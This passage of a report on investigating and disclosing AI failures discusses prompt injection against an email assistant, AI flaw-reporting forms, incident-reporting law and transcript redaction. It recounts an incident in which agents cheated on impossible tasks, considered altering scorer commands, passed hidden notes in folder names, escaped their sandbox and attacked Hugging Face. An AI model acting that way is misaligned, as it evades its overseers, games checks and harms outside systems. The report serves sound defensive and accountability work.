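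A partial fix can still be useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They also observe that real attackers tend to use simple methods, and marking may stop many of those. But the remaining risk depends heavily on how many times an attacker tries. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

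An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack on that method. In most set-ups the attacking program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper claims robustness only against fixed attacks and calls robustness against adaptive ones an open question. The engineers could state the remaining risk of their markers in the same way, adding how many new emails the testers tried and how well the best one worked.

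### What practitioners want from a report

Recommendations are part of what people who do this work think a report should contain. Ji and Shea-Blymyer, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, interviewed 17 AI red-teaming practitioners for CSET. The practitioners agreed on four things to report:

- the threat model, meaning who the attacker is and what they want and can do
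- details of the method
- the harms that the testers produced
- information that someone can use to reduce the risk

In CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer conclude that the threat model and the organisation's circumstances are the biggest influences on a red-teaming exercise. The threat model also limits which recommendations the evidence can support. They give the example of a tool that uses prompt injection to make an office assistant email confidential information. Results from that tool would not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure without an attacker's involvement. Requiring approval for outgoing email would help prevent the leak but not the destruction.

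Microsoft's scheme links the headings in its red team's case reports and adds the mitigations that address each weakness. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' email example, a scammer (actor) hides instructions in a message (technique). The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data (weakness), so it shows the user a malicious link that could install harmful software (impact). The actor can also be an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident.

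The scheme allows for several weaknesses in one attack and several mitigations for one weakness. In one case, Microsoft's testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated component. An attacker might have been able to reach internal systems by uploading a specially made video file. The product's developers updated the component to remove the known flaw and isolated it from the network, which would limit the damage from any future flaw. Marking and approval combine in the same way. A report that follows the scheme would still need a test of each mitigation and a statement of the remaining risk.

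In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compare AI red teaming with conventional red teaming in cybersecurity. They note that a small code change often fixes a conventional flaw, while many flaws in AI models have no known fix. A few conventional flaws also lack one, including Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. In these cases, engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add other layers of protection.

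Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend treating an unfixable flaw as a class and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. For the email assistant, the class would be "the model obeys instructions in retrieved text" and the vulnerability the invisible text that leaks an invoice. The company could close the vulnerability after adding its two fixes, but should leave the class open.

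They also want testers and the organisation being tested to agree at the start on what material the organisation will need to develop fixes. In the review they draw on, none of the 99 papers on AI red teaming mentioned this preparatory stage, and none of the 69 on conventional red teaming mentioned an attack on an AI component.

Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the model or the software around it. The email case supports them, because the most reliable fix there is to change a permission. They were replying to some people's view that AI differs enough from other software to need its own disclosure centres and reward programmes, and that cybersecurity's rules would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

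### Should testers propose the fix?

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. This division makes sense because an outside tester may never have seen the scaffold's code and may not know that a proposed filter would block half the company's legitimate mail. A tester who designed the fix might also be less eager to break it.

But the tester often knows more than anyone else about how the attack behaves. If the tester has found that removing the fake system message hardly reduces the leaks, a product team that doesn't know this could spend weeks building a filter for fake system messages. The practitioners whom Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed wanted information that people could act on. Sinha and colleagues write that testers in conventional red teaming demonstrate the flaw, argue fairly for how serious it is, and work with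 the host to develop and carry out the remedy. Even Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continually combining attack and defence may work better than a single round of red teaming.

Testers should probably report every change they tried and its effect, and label any untested idea as a suggestion. The product team should choose the fix, since it knows the trade-offs and will have to maintain the result. The testers should then attack the fixed system again. Microsoft used repeated rounds of testing and fixing on its Phi-3 models, partly because a fix can introduce new risks.

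A recommendation may also matter to companies that never receive it. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

### OpenAI's remedies after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI announced remedies for the causes it had identified in the models' behaviour and in its own security. The remedy for impossible tasks is clearest in the blog post that accompanied its technical report.

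| Stated cause | Main remedies | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training sometimes rewarded cheating | Detect and discourage misaligned behaviour throughout training, and intervene when it passes a threshold | Models cheat less |
| Models persisted with impossible tasks | Give credit for recognising a broken task and stopping safely | Models stop sooner |
| Agents were influenced by other agents' messages | Train models to resist messages from unverified channels | Models ignore strangers' requests |
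| Agents escaped from their isolated environment | Remove the package server, run risky code in virtual machines and add two independent layers of network controls | Misbehaving agents can reach less |
| Staff did not act on early warnings | Monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and define who must respond and who can stop a run | Staff stop an attack sooner |

OpenAI needed more than a patch in early July. After agents took over and overloaded the package server, OpenAI removed the login details the agents shared and blocked the vulnerable routes. It resumed its tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began passing notes in folder names, and by the end of 9 July they had reached the internet through a different flaw. The patch had closed particular routes, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out.

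The remedy for missed warnings is the one most closely tied to a documented failure. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, and in June on-call staff let a run continue after an alert. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also wants to build a system that stops a test automatically if nobody responds.

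OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It also ran the reviewing model from its commercial coding agent on some of the attack's transcripts, and in preliminary tests the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These results are useful, but like rerunning the original malicious email, they only test against a known attack. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after it knew what the attack looked like, and it does not say how often the monitor raises false alarms. Anthropic's new monitors also give reason for caution, because they missed one of the company's own incidents when a model's reasoning described everything as a simulation.

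Critics accept that many of these steps are sensible but argue that they mostly treat symptoms of the underlying problem, which is that training produced models that look for ways to cheat. They argue that impossible tasks will always slip into large training sets and security will sometimes fail, so a safe model has to behave well when both happen. They also object when OpenAI describes safeguards around a model as ways to reduce misalignment, since a model that is blocked from misbehaving may still be trying to. Some fear that relying too heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning could teach models to hide their intentions.

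The objection is weakest against the security measures. The email assistant's approval step doesn't change the model either, yet it is the more dependable of the two fixes. OpenAI's plan also includes changes to training, so it does not ignore the cause its critics consider most important. Anthropic's test of letting a model end a broken task offers some support for teaching models to stop, although Anthropic changed the model's instructions rather than its training.

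The objection applies more strongly to the training remedies, because OpenAI describes what it intends to do without showing that it works. The test OpenAI built after the attack would be suitable, but the company has published no results from it for a model trained with the new methods. A convincing version would give such a model impossible tasks, plenty of time and messages from other agents, inside a secure environment. OpenAI would have to leave out the commercial system prompt and scaffold, because they could make the model behave better even if the new training had no effect.

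## Do reporting forms and laws ask for the evidence that an explanation needs?

Forms for reporting AI flaws usually ask what happened and how serious it was. Developers largely depend on reporters to volunteer the evidence needed to explain the failure. Laws in the EU and California now require some developers to report serious incidents to an authority within days. These laws require much less information about causes, and the EU has postponed some of the rules that would make a good explanation possible.

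### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems from AI developers, security organisations, public databases and the OECD. The shortest form, which OpenAI runs on the bug-bounty site Bugcrowd, had 7 fields. The longest, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. The researchers also listed 29 kinds of information that a form might request and counted how many each system covered. These are some of the results:

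| System | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |

The number of fields in a form is a poor guide to how many kinds of information it collects. OpenAI's form has 7 fields but covers more kinds of information than the AI Incident Database's form, which has 19. The OECD's framework covers more than MITRE's form with just over half as many fields, although it is not yet a public form and only some governments use it, and only internally.

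The list of 29 is also too coarse for judging whether a report could support an explanation. It includes steps for reproducing the problem, supporting evidence and underlying technical causes, but it has no separate entry for a transcript, an exact model version or the access route. A form therefore counts as collecting evidence if it accepts one screenshot, and as identifying the system if it accepts "GPT-4". A form could cover all 29 without asking for the sampling settings, the tester's instructions or the failed attempts.

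Most of the forms also lack proper fields for the version, the access route and the reporter's location, which developers need. Without the access route, engineers may test the model through an API when the failure occurred on a website with different filters.

Whether anyone finds the cause also depends on who sees the report. Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. If the same malicious email works on assistants from three companies, that is evidence of a cause the models have in common. Nobody would notice the pattern if each company had only its own report.

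### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is meant to let someone write one report and send it to everyone concerned. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe the two years of work behind it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They and their colleagues first argued for legal protection for researchers who test AI in good faith, and for disclosure rules that cover safety as well as security. They tried out these ideas at DEF CON. Their 2025 proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others), then set out the infrastructure and practices that outsiders would need to report flaws. FLARE-AI follows the proposal in accepting every kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm.

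Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, and most of the organisations were in North America or Europe. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next. Someone who had tried the invoice attack on a test mailbox would answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so the form would treat the finding as a vulnerability and ask about the attacker's aims and resources.

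The form requires only six fields, which cover basics such as the system involved, what happened and the effects. The reporter can fill in up to 30. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics that support the finding, files with a description of each, and the factors thought to be responsible. The form also has a field for a session identifier, which may be the most useful for finding the cause because the developer can use it to look up its logs of the conversation. Several developers wanted the form to generate a link to the session automatically.

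A tester who completed only the required fields could still submit something very close to the two-sentence account of the email attack. The system and version entries can also be imprecise, as in the sample report that Longpre and colleagues print. That report describes a method for extracting part of a model's internal numbers, and gives the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)" and the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo". Those are three access routes and the name of a model that OpenAI updated several times. An engineer would have to search the free-text steps for reproducing the attack to learn that it needs the API.

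At its release on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it produced a machine-readable file and a list of suggested recipients. A reporter can also download the file and send it privately, without FLARE-AI storing the report.

### A short form or a full record

In the consultation, reporters generally wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one. Developers have good reason not to discourage reporters. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But a report that the developer cannot reproduce or match to a log may do little to help find the cause.

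FLARE-AI's first answer is to require very little information, which works well when the developer can recover the rest. If someone reports a jailbreak on a developer's own website and gives the session identifier, the developer probably has the full conversation, the exact version and the filter's decisions. It works less well for the email assistant because the evidence is in several places. The model's provider may have the text the model received, but only the company that runs the assistant knows its permissions and what was in the mailbox. If a tester reports the finding only to the provider, the provider may never learn that the assistant could send mail without approval. It would help to also require a session identifier, or at least the exact time and product name, and to accept "unknown" as an answer.

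Recipients can also ask for more after the first report, as the DEF CON judges did when they wanted more prompts from one participant. A form that demanded all 20 at the start might have discouraged the participant. But this approach requires someone to read each report and reply, and security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that many near-identical reports could flood the system.

The second answer is to make later questions depend on earlier responses. This spares people irrelevant questions, but FLARE-AI's opening questions are about harm and intent, which are more useful for deciding who should receive a report than what evidence it needs. A report of a chatbot jailbreak needs the whole conversation, while a report of an agent's failure also needs the tool calls and the final state. Asking whether the system could act, for example by sending mail or running code, would be a simple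 way to determine which evidence to request.

Some questions are hard to answer however well the form is organised. Academic researchers in the consultation doubted that an outsider could know whether training data or a system prompt had caused a flaw in a closed system. They suggested making the question about cause optional and asking only for the reporter's best assessment. That seems right if the recipient treats the answer as a hypothesis. Otherwise, a confident entry under "responsible factors" could lead engineers to investigate the wrong component, as the unseen WildGuard setting could have done at DEF CON.

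Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or helps developers handle them faster. The sessions with security researchers uncovered unclear terms and missing options, which the team corrected, but the sessions could not show how many ordinary users would finish the form. A fairly easy test would be to give some reporters the six required fields and others a longer version, then count how many reports of each kind a developer could reproduce.

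The third answer, which Sidhu and colleagues recommend for incidents, is an early notice followed by fuller reports. Anthropic's experience strongly supports this approach, because the company withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed only after it had rerun the models. A rule requiring a final explanation within two weeks would have put those claims on record. But an early notice helps only if someone preserves the evidence in the meantime. When developers delete logs after 30 days by default, the first notice should also prompt them to stop.

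### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
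- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadline is two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. The provider has to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Establishing a link requires much less than explaining the incident. In the email case, the provider could do it by showing that the assistant sent the invoice, without finding out why it obeyed the hidden text.

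Article 73 does contain some of what an investigator needs. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate without delay, and the investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not change the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is sensible because a company that repaired its email assistant without keeping a copy of the old set-up could no longer rerun the attack on it.

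Article 73 probably has little effect in practice yet. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The postponed rules include the ones that classify a system as high-risk, as well as the duties to build in automatic logging and to keep the logs for at least six months.

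Different duties apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act describes as posing systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not postpone the duty.

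"Relevant information" could mean almost anything. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, is more specific. It calls for a root-cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to calling for an explanation, but a provider could still satisfy it with a plausible, untested account.

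The European Commission has also published templates for both kinds of provider. It issued a draft for high-risk systems in September 2025, together with guidance. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the draft has five sections and is meant to give authorities across the EU consistent and comparable data. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission at first asks only what went wrong and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. act legal adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A company that feared otherwise would have a strong reason to describe causes vaguely.

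### California's law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. They must report what it defines as a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
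- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

The last kind does not require any harm, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. New York has adopted the same definition.

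The report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give a cause or include any evidence.

It is doubtful whether the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so the clause on deception seems the most relevant. METR found that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans, although it was less certain of this than of its other findings. So regulators would need a good explanation of the agents' behaviour just to decide whether the developer had to report the attack.

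### Notifying and explaining

A developer has met a duty to notify once the authority knows that an incident happened. It would meet a duty to explain only by identifying the conditions that made the incident possible and giving evidence for each. The rules now on the books fall mostly into the first group:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires about causes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
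| Article 73, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | A likely link between system and harm, then an investigation | Applies, but the rules on what counts as high-risk do not yet |
| Article 55, EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Relevant information" and possible corrective measures | Applies |
| SB 53, California | Developers of frontier models | Nothing beyond a short description | Applies |
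| Article 75a, EU AI Act | Companies supervised by the EU's AI Office | Explanations and access, if the AI Office orders them | Applies |

The new Article 75a could be the most important provision for explanations. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order the companies it supervises to explain their systems, provide access to them and retain data. During an inspection, it can copy records and question staff. It can also appoint outside experts, who might be able to run the kinds of tests METR could not run on OpenAI's main model.

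These powers exist to check whether a company has complied with the act, so an inspection might establish that a developer followed its risk procedures without finding out why its model attacked someone. The AI Office also can't use them until it knows that something has happened, and an order to retain data cannot bring back logs that the company has already deleted. The email assistant would normally be outside the office's remit, because the company behind it rents its model from another provider.

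The AI Office can also fine companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These fines are reasonable, but they may make companies reluctant to share early hypotheses, which are often wrong. If companies labelled each cause as tested or suspected, they could answer early without claiming more than they know.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such questioning can lead from a notice to an explanation, but only if regulators choose to ask and know what to ask for.

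Most testers' findings will never reach this stage. A leaked invoice would not normally be a serious incident under either law, and a successful attack on a test mailbox harms nobody. Some researchers at CSET want mandatory reporting to cover all incidents and near misses. This would reveal patterns invisible in single cases, but authorities would have many more reports to read, and most would probably contain little evidence about causes unless the forms improved too.

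### What the rules leave open

Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on what incident reports are for. A report could contain enough for someone to work out the cause, or it could simply identify cases that deserve an investigation. It could also feed a database in which people look for patterns. These purposes require different information, and the existing frameworks reflect different choices:

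| Framework | What it asks about the system | What it asks about causes |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Product identifiers and software versions | Likely cause first, root cause later |
| OECD | How people used the system, how independently it acted, whether it interacted with others | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse, human error and overreliance |
| CSET | Detailed technical documents, such as model cards | Broad causal categories from the start |

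The OECD usefully distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor, but a reporter who has read only the transcript has no good way to tell which is which. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. Ready-made categories can also leave out detail, because a reporter can tick "human error" without saying who did what.

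Even dates can be ambiguous, since an incident could "end" when the developer fixes the system or when the harm stops. There is also no settled rule for counting repeated failures. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a database could record this as one incident or as hundreds. A single entry would hide that different agents had different motives, but hundreds of entries would make one faulty test look like a widespread problem.

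The largest gap is that a rule can require a root-cause analysis without specifying how to do it. Sidhu and colleagues point to the framework by Ezell and colleagues and to fault-tree analysis as possible methods. Fault-tree analysis starts from the failure and works backwards through the combinations of conditions that could have produced it. One project used language models to generate candidate causes for such a tree from incident reports. Both methods help investigators generate hypotheses and check that they have not overlooked a level, such as the organisation, but neither replaces a rerun with one condition changed.

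Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that improves on existing ones in several ways. Reporters first describe what the system visibly did, without explaining it, and give suspected contributing factors in a separate section. They must name the model version, and they mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports carry the same identifier as the first, so readers can follow how the account changed.

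However, the template has no field for a transcript, the steps to reproduce the failure or the number of attempts, and it uses the same question about causes at every stage. This is fine for a first notice, but a final report should also have to state, for each cause, what the investigators changed, how many times they ran each version and how often the failure occurred. If they could not rerun the system, they should have to explain why, such as a deleted log, a retired model or a provider that refused access.

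## How much of a transcript can be published?

Investigators need a full record to explain a failure, but they don't have to publish all of it. The email assistant's transcript contains the hidden text that fooled the model, which an attacker could reuse; an employee's mail, whose writers never agreed to its publication; and the company's system prompt, which a competitor might copy. The company should keep the whole transcript, restrict who can see it, and decide separately what to release.

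### Reasons for withholding

The most common worry is that an attacker could use what the company publishes. In ordinary software, this danger mostly ends once users install a fix. It lasts longer with language models, because many of their flaws have no complete fix and the same text may work on other companies' models. If the engineers published the malicious email after adding their approval step, it could still cause an assistant without such a step to leak invoices.

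Without the email, though, a reader can't rerun the attack or check the engineers' claims about its wording. The engineers may report that the text imitated a system message, when it also contained a deadline that mattered more. Leaving out part of a harmful answer causes a similar problem, as the Scots Gaelic jailbreak showed. Anyone who withholds an answer should at least publish the scoring rule and have a second person apply it to the full text.

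There is much less reason to withhold an attack that is already circulating. Longpre and colleagues observe that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Organisations that receive reports told them it is critical to know whether a flaw is already public. Of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, only those of Google and CERT, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, include this question.

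Published transcripts may also end up in training data, where a future model could learn how investigators detect misbehaviour. A publisher can add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the file out, but nobody enforces its use.

Personal data is often easier to remove without weakening the explanation. The engineers could consistently replace each name with a label such as "employee 1". They would have to preserve the difference between addresses inside and outside the company, since that difference makes the forwarded invoice a leak. Labels may still hide some evidence. If the tester's address closely resembled a real supplier's, readers couldn't see the resemblance or judge whether it had helped the attack. FLARE-AI automatically scans free text for personal information, but software of this kind can't identify which details matter to the cause.

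Trade secrets are harder for an outsider to assess, because only the company knows what is secret and what it is worth. System prompts, filter settings, training methods and a model's raw reasoning can all have commercial value, but an investigator would also look there for contributing factors. Without the system prompt, a reader can't rule out that it contained an instruction to carry out requests found in email. A company also has an interest in calling an embarrassing instruction a trade secret.

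Some material is illegal even to possess, so the usual advice to save everything doesn't apply to it. The main example is child sexual abuse material, including images that a model has generated. A tester who saves such an image as evidence, or attaches it to a report, may be committing a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters guidance on this, although Google has a separate route for reporting illegal content. Child safety experts warned the team that a reporting form could accidentally distribute the material. FLARE-AI therefore blocks the normal submission of such reports and refers people to specialised authorities, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

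Readers of a public report on such a flaw can check almost nothing about the output, including whether it was illegal, so they have to rely on the authority that examined it. An engineer could still use the model's version, the access route and the time, which are all legal to keep.

### What to publish instead

A company that can't release a whole transcript has several other options:

| What the company releases | What readers can check | What they have to trust |
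|---|---|---|
| A short public report, with a full private one | Whether the argument is consistent | That the private evidence supports it |
| Paraphrases, marked as such | What the writer thinks a passage meant | The wording, and anything ambiguous in it |
| The full transcript after a delay | Everything in it, once it appears | The company's account until then |
| The transcript, to vetted researchers only | Whether outsiders agree with the company | The choice of researchers and the terms they accepted |
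| Results and settings, without the attack text | The design, the number of runs and the arithmetic | That the attack text matches its description |

For the email assistant, publishing the results and settings would probably be best. The engineers could describe the two features of the hidden text and give the leak rate for all four versions of the email, along with the model's version, the judge's rule and the number of runs. Other testers could then write their own emails with the same features. If the pattern reappeared, that would be better evidence of a general weakness than another run of the original email. If it didn't, the testers couldn't tell whether the explanation was wrong or their emails were too different from the original.

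Delaying publication gives the developer time to make repairs, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to hurry. Longpre and colleagues cite research on ordinary software in which disclosure by outsiders greatly accelerated companies' patches. They also point out that a flaw in a hosted product may no longer be reproducible after the repair. If the transcript appears after that, readers may be unable to test it unless the developer has kept the old version. A delay that lasts until the flaw is fixed could also continue indefinitely, so it is better to set a fixed date. FLARE-AI lets reporters say when they intend to publish, for example within 30 days.

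Different recipients can receive different versions of the same report. FLARE-AI's design sends the full technical details to developers and only the public information to incident databases. The company could also publish a hash of the full transcript. A court or regulator that later obtained the private copy could then check whether anyone had altered it since the hash was published.

### Disclosure policies and a public release

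Nine of the 12 reporting systems in the survey have some way of making a reported issue public. They include Anthropic's and Google's vulnerability programmes and OpenAI's bug bounty, but not the form on which OpenAI's users report harmful content. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make the reports they receive public. They also cite a study of AI vendors' policies, which found that many vendors had no clearly defined channel for disclosure.

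In September 2026, a group of outside researchers published a report on DSEwiki, an old and almost unused German wiki that AI agents had turned into a message board. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, agents using 3,700 names posted there over six weeks, sharing test answers and discussing ways to escape their restricted environment. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses. The researchers released a redacted version because of what the original server logs exposed.

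Others quickly used the release. Within about a week, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers were finding more sites where agents had gathered. US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited the posts in a letter asking OpenAI to list every website its agents had used in this way. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that attack.

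The volunteers could look for similar messages elsewhere because they had seen real ones. This would have been much harder with only a summary. But messages on a wiki record what agents told one another, not their reasoning or everything they did, and the researchers acknowledged gaps in their understanding of the agents' actions. METR's investigators, by contrast, had the reasoning of almost every agent on the main message board but could publish very little of it.

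### Thirty excerpts from 1,300 transcripts

When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, which it said were unredacted. Their private report to OpenAI included over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. According to METR, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty excerpts to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part they weren't sure they had understood.

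These marks matter because agents' reasoning can be hard to interpret. One agent had found a way to intercept its own commands and thought this might help it pass. In the paraphrase, the agent plans to alter the command that submits its answer. The investigators marked this part as doubtful and noted that the agent may have meant to intercept the scorer's commands instead. Readers could have judged for themselves if they had seen the original words. In another case, the investigators were so unsure of the meaning that they printed neither the excerpt nor a paraphrase.

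OpenAI removed other details, again to protect its intellectual property. Several of these concern resets, in which an agent's environment returned to an earlier state and part of its transcript disappeared.

| What OpenAI removed | What readers can't check |
|---|---|
| Context on how the main model was trained and used | Whether this helps to explain the attack |
| Some figures on the amount of data | How much of it anyone could have read |
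| How the estimated times allow for resets | Whether those times are reliable near a reset |
| Why one estimate of the activity lost in resets was too high | Whether METR's figure of 3% to 4% is better than the original 7.5% |

Most of these removals probably make little difference. Readers can roughly check the estimate of lost activity. Two of the 100 messages that METR traced came from periods erased by a reset, which is consistent with a loss of 3% to 4%, although with so few messages the 95% interval reaches 7%. The missing context on training is more serious, because OpenAI itself attributes part of the agents' behaviour to training.

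The exact task prompt is missing too. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI that both reports described the prompt and the scoring incentives without reproducing them. METR summarises the rule against using other weaknesses. However, its precise wording could matter a great deal, because the agents expressed so much concern about being caught breaking it.

Public material fills part of this gap. One reader of METR's report called the agents' belief that the scorer was strict a confabulation. Another replied that the benchmark's published code does penalise flags obtained in unintended ways, and the first reader withdrew the word. Nobody outside OpenAI could have settled a similar disagreement about the prompt.

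For everything else that OpenAI removed, readers depend on a statement on the first page of METR's report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI and METR tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and if they had failed to agree on an important one, METR would have indicated this in the statement. OpenAI could therefore keep an important fact secret, but it couldn't easily hide that something important was missing. The statement still relies on METR's judgement of what is important, and it covers only the questions METR had agreed to answer.

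OpenAI's feedback also led METR to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone, which gives critics another reason to doubt the investigation's independence. METR accepted the terms mainly because it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

But METR was free to say what evidence it lacked, which may have been more useful to readers than another seventy excerpts. On 3 August, the investigators asked OpenAI for broader data, and offered to continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to have them continue without it, saying that the data would take too long to assemble. After reading their next draft, it supplied a more complete set.

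This doesn't answer the criticism about who controls access. Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests and whether they had seen the prompt logs for the whole period. By METR's own account, the investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of data.

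METR has accepted different terms for other work. METR (2025) reviewed the methods of OpenAI's safety tests on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published post. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could reveal, but METR states that none had editorial control. The second arrangement is better because it lets a company protect its secrets without letting it soften the conclusions.

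Reviewers can also help readers judge redactions. METR (2025) read a risk report by Anthropic with and without its redactions, and concluded that Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions justified them on balance. If readers trust the reviewer, this kind of review is probably the best available answer to the suspicion that a company is using trade secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. A list of what was removed also helps. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato told readers that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI.

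### Keeping the full record safe

A company still has to store the material it decides not to publish, and someone may steal it. In August, METR (2026) described two of its own security incidents. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A software bug silently turned off the login, and an attacker asked one of the agents for the key it used to reach AI models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much model time. It believes the attacker took only the key.

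The second incident, in May, put transcripts at risk. Attackers were using AI agents heavily to probe METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have let a visitor read unpublished data. The database behind the viewer was supposed to contain only data from public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive material. After learning of the attacks, METR briefly took the vulnerable part offline, then restored it without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug. METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered it or read anything private.

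METR sorts its data into four levels:

- data it has published
- unpublished results and transcripts from public models
- results from private models, and any transcripts that include reasoning the developer normally hides
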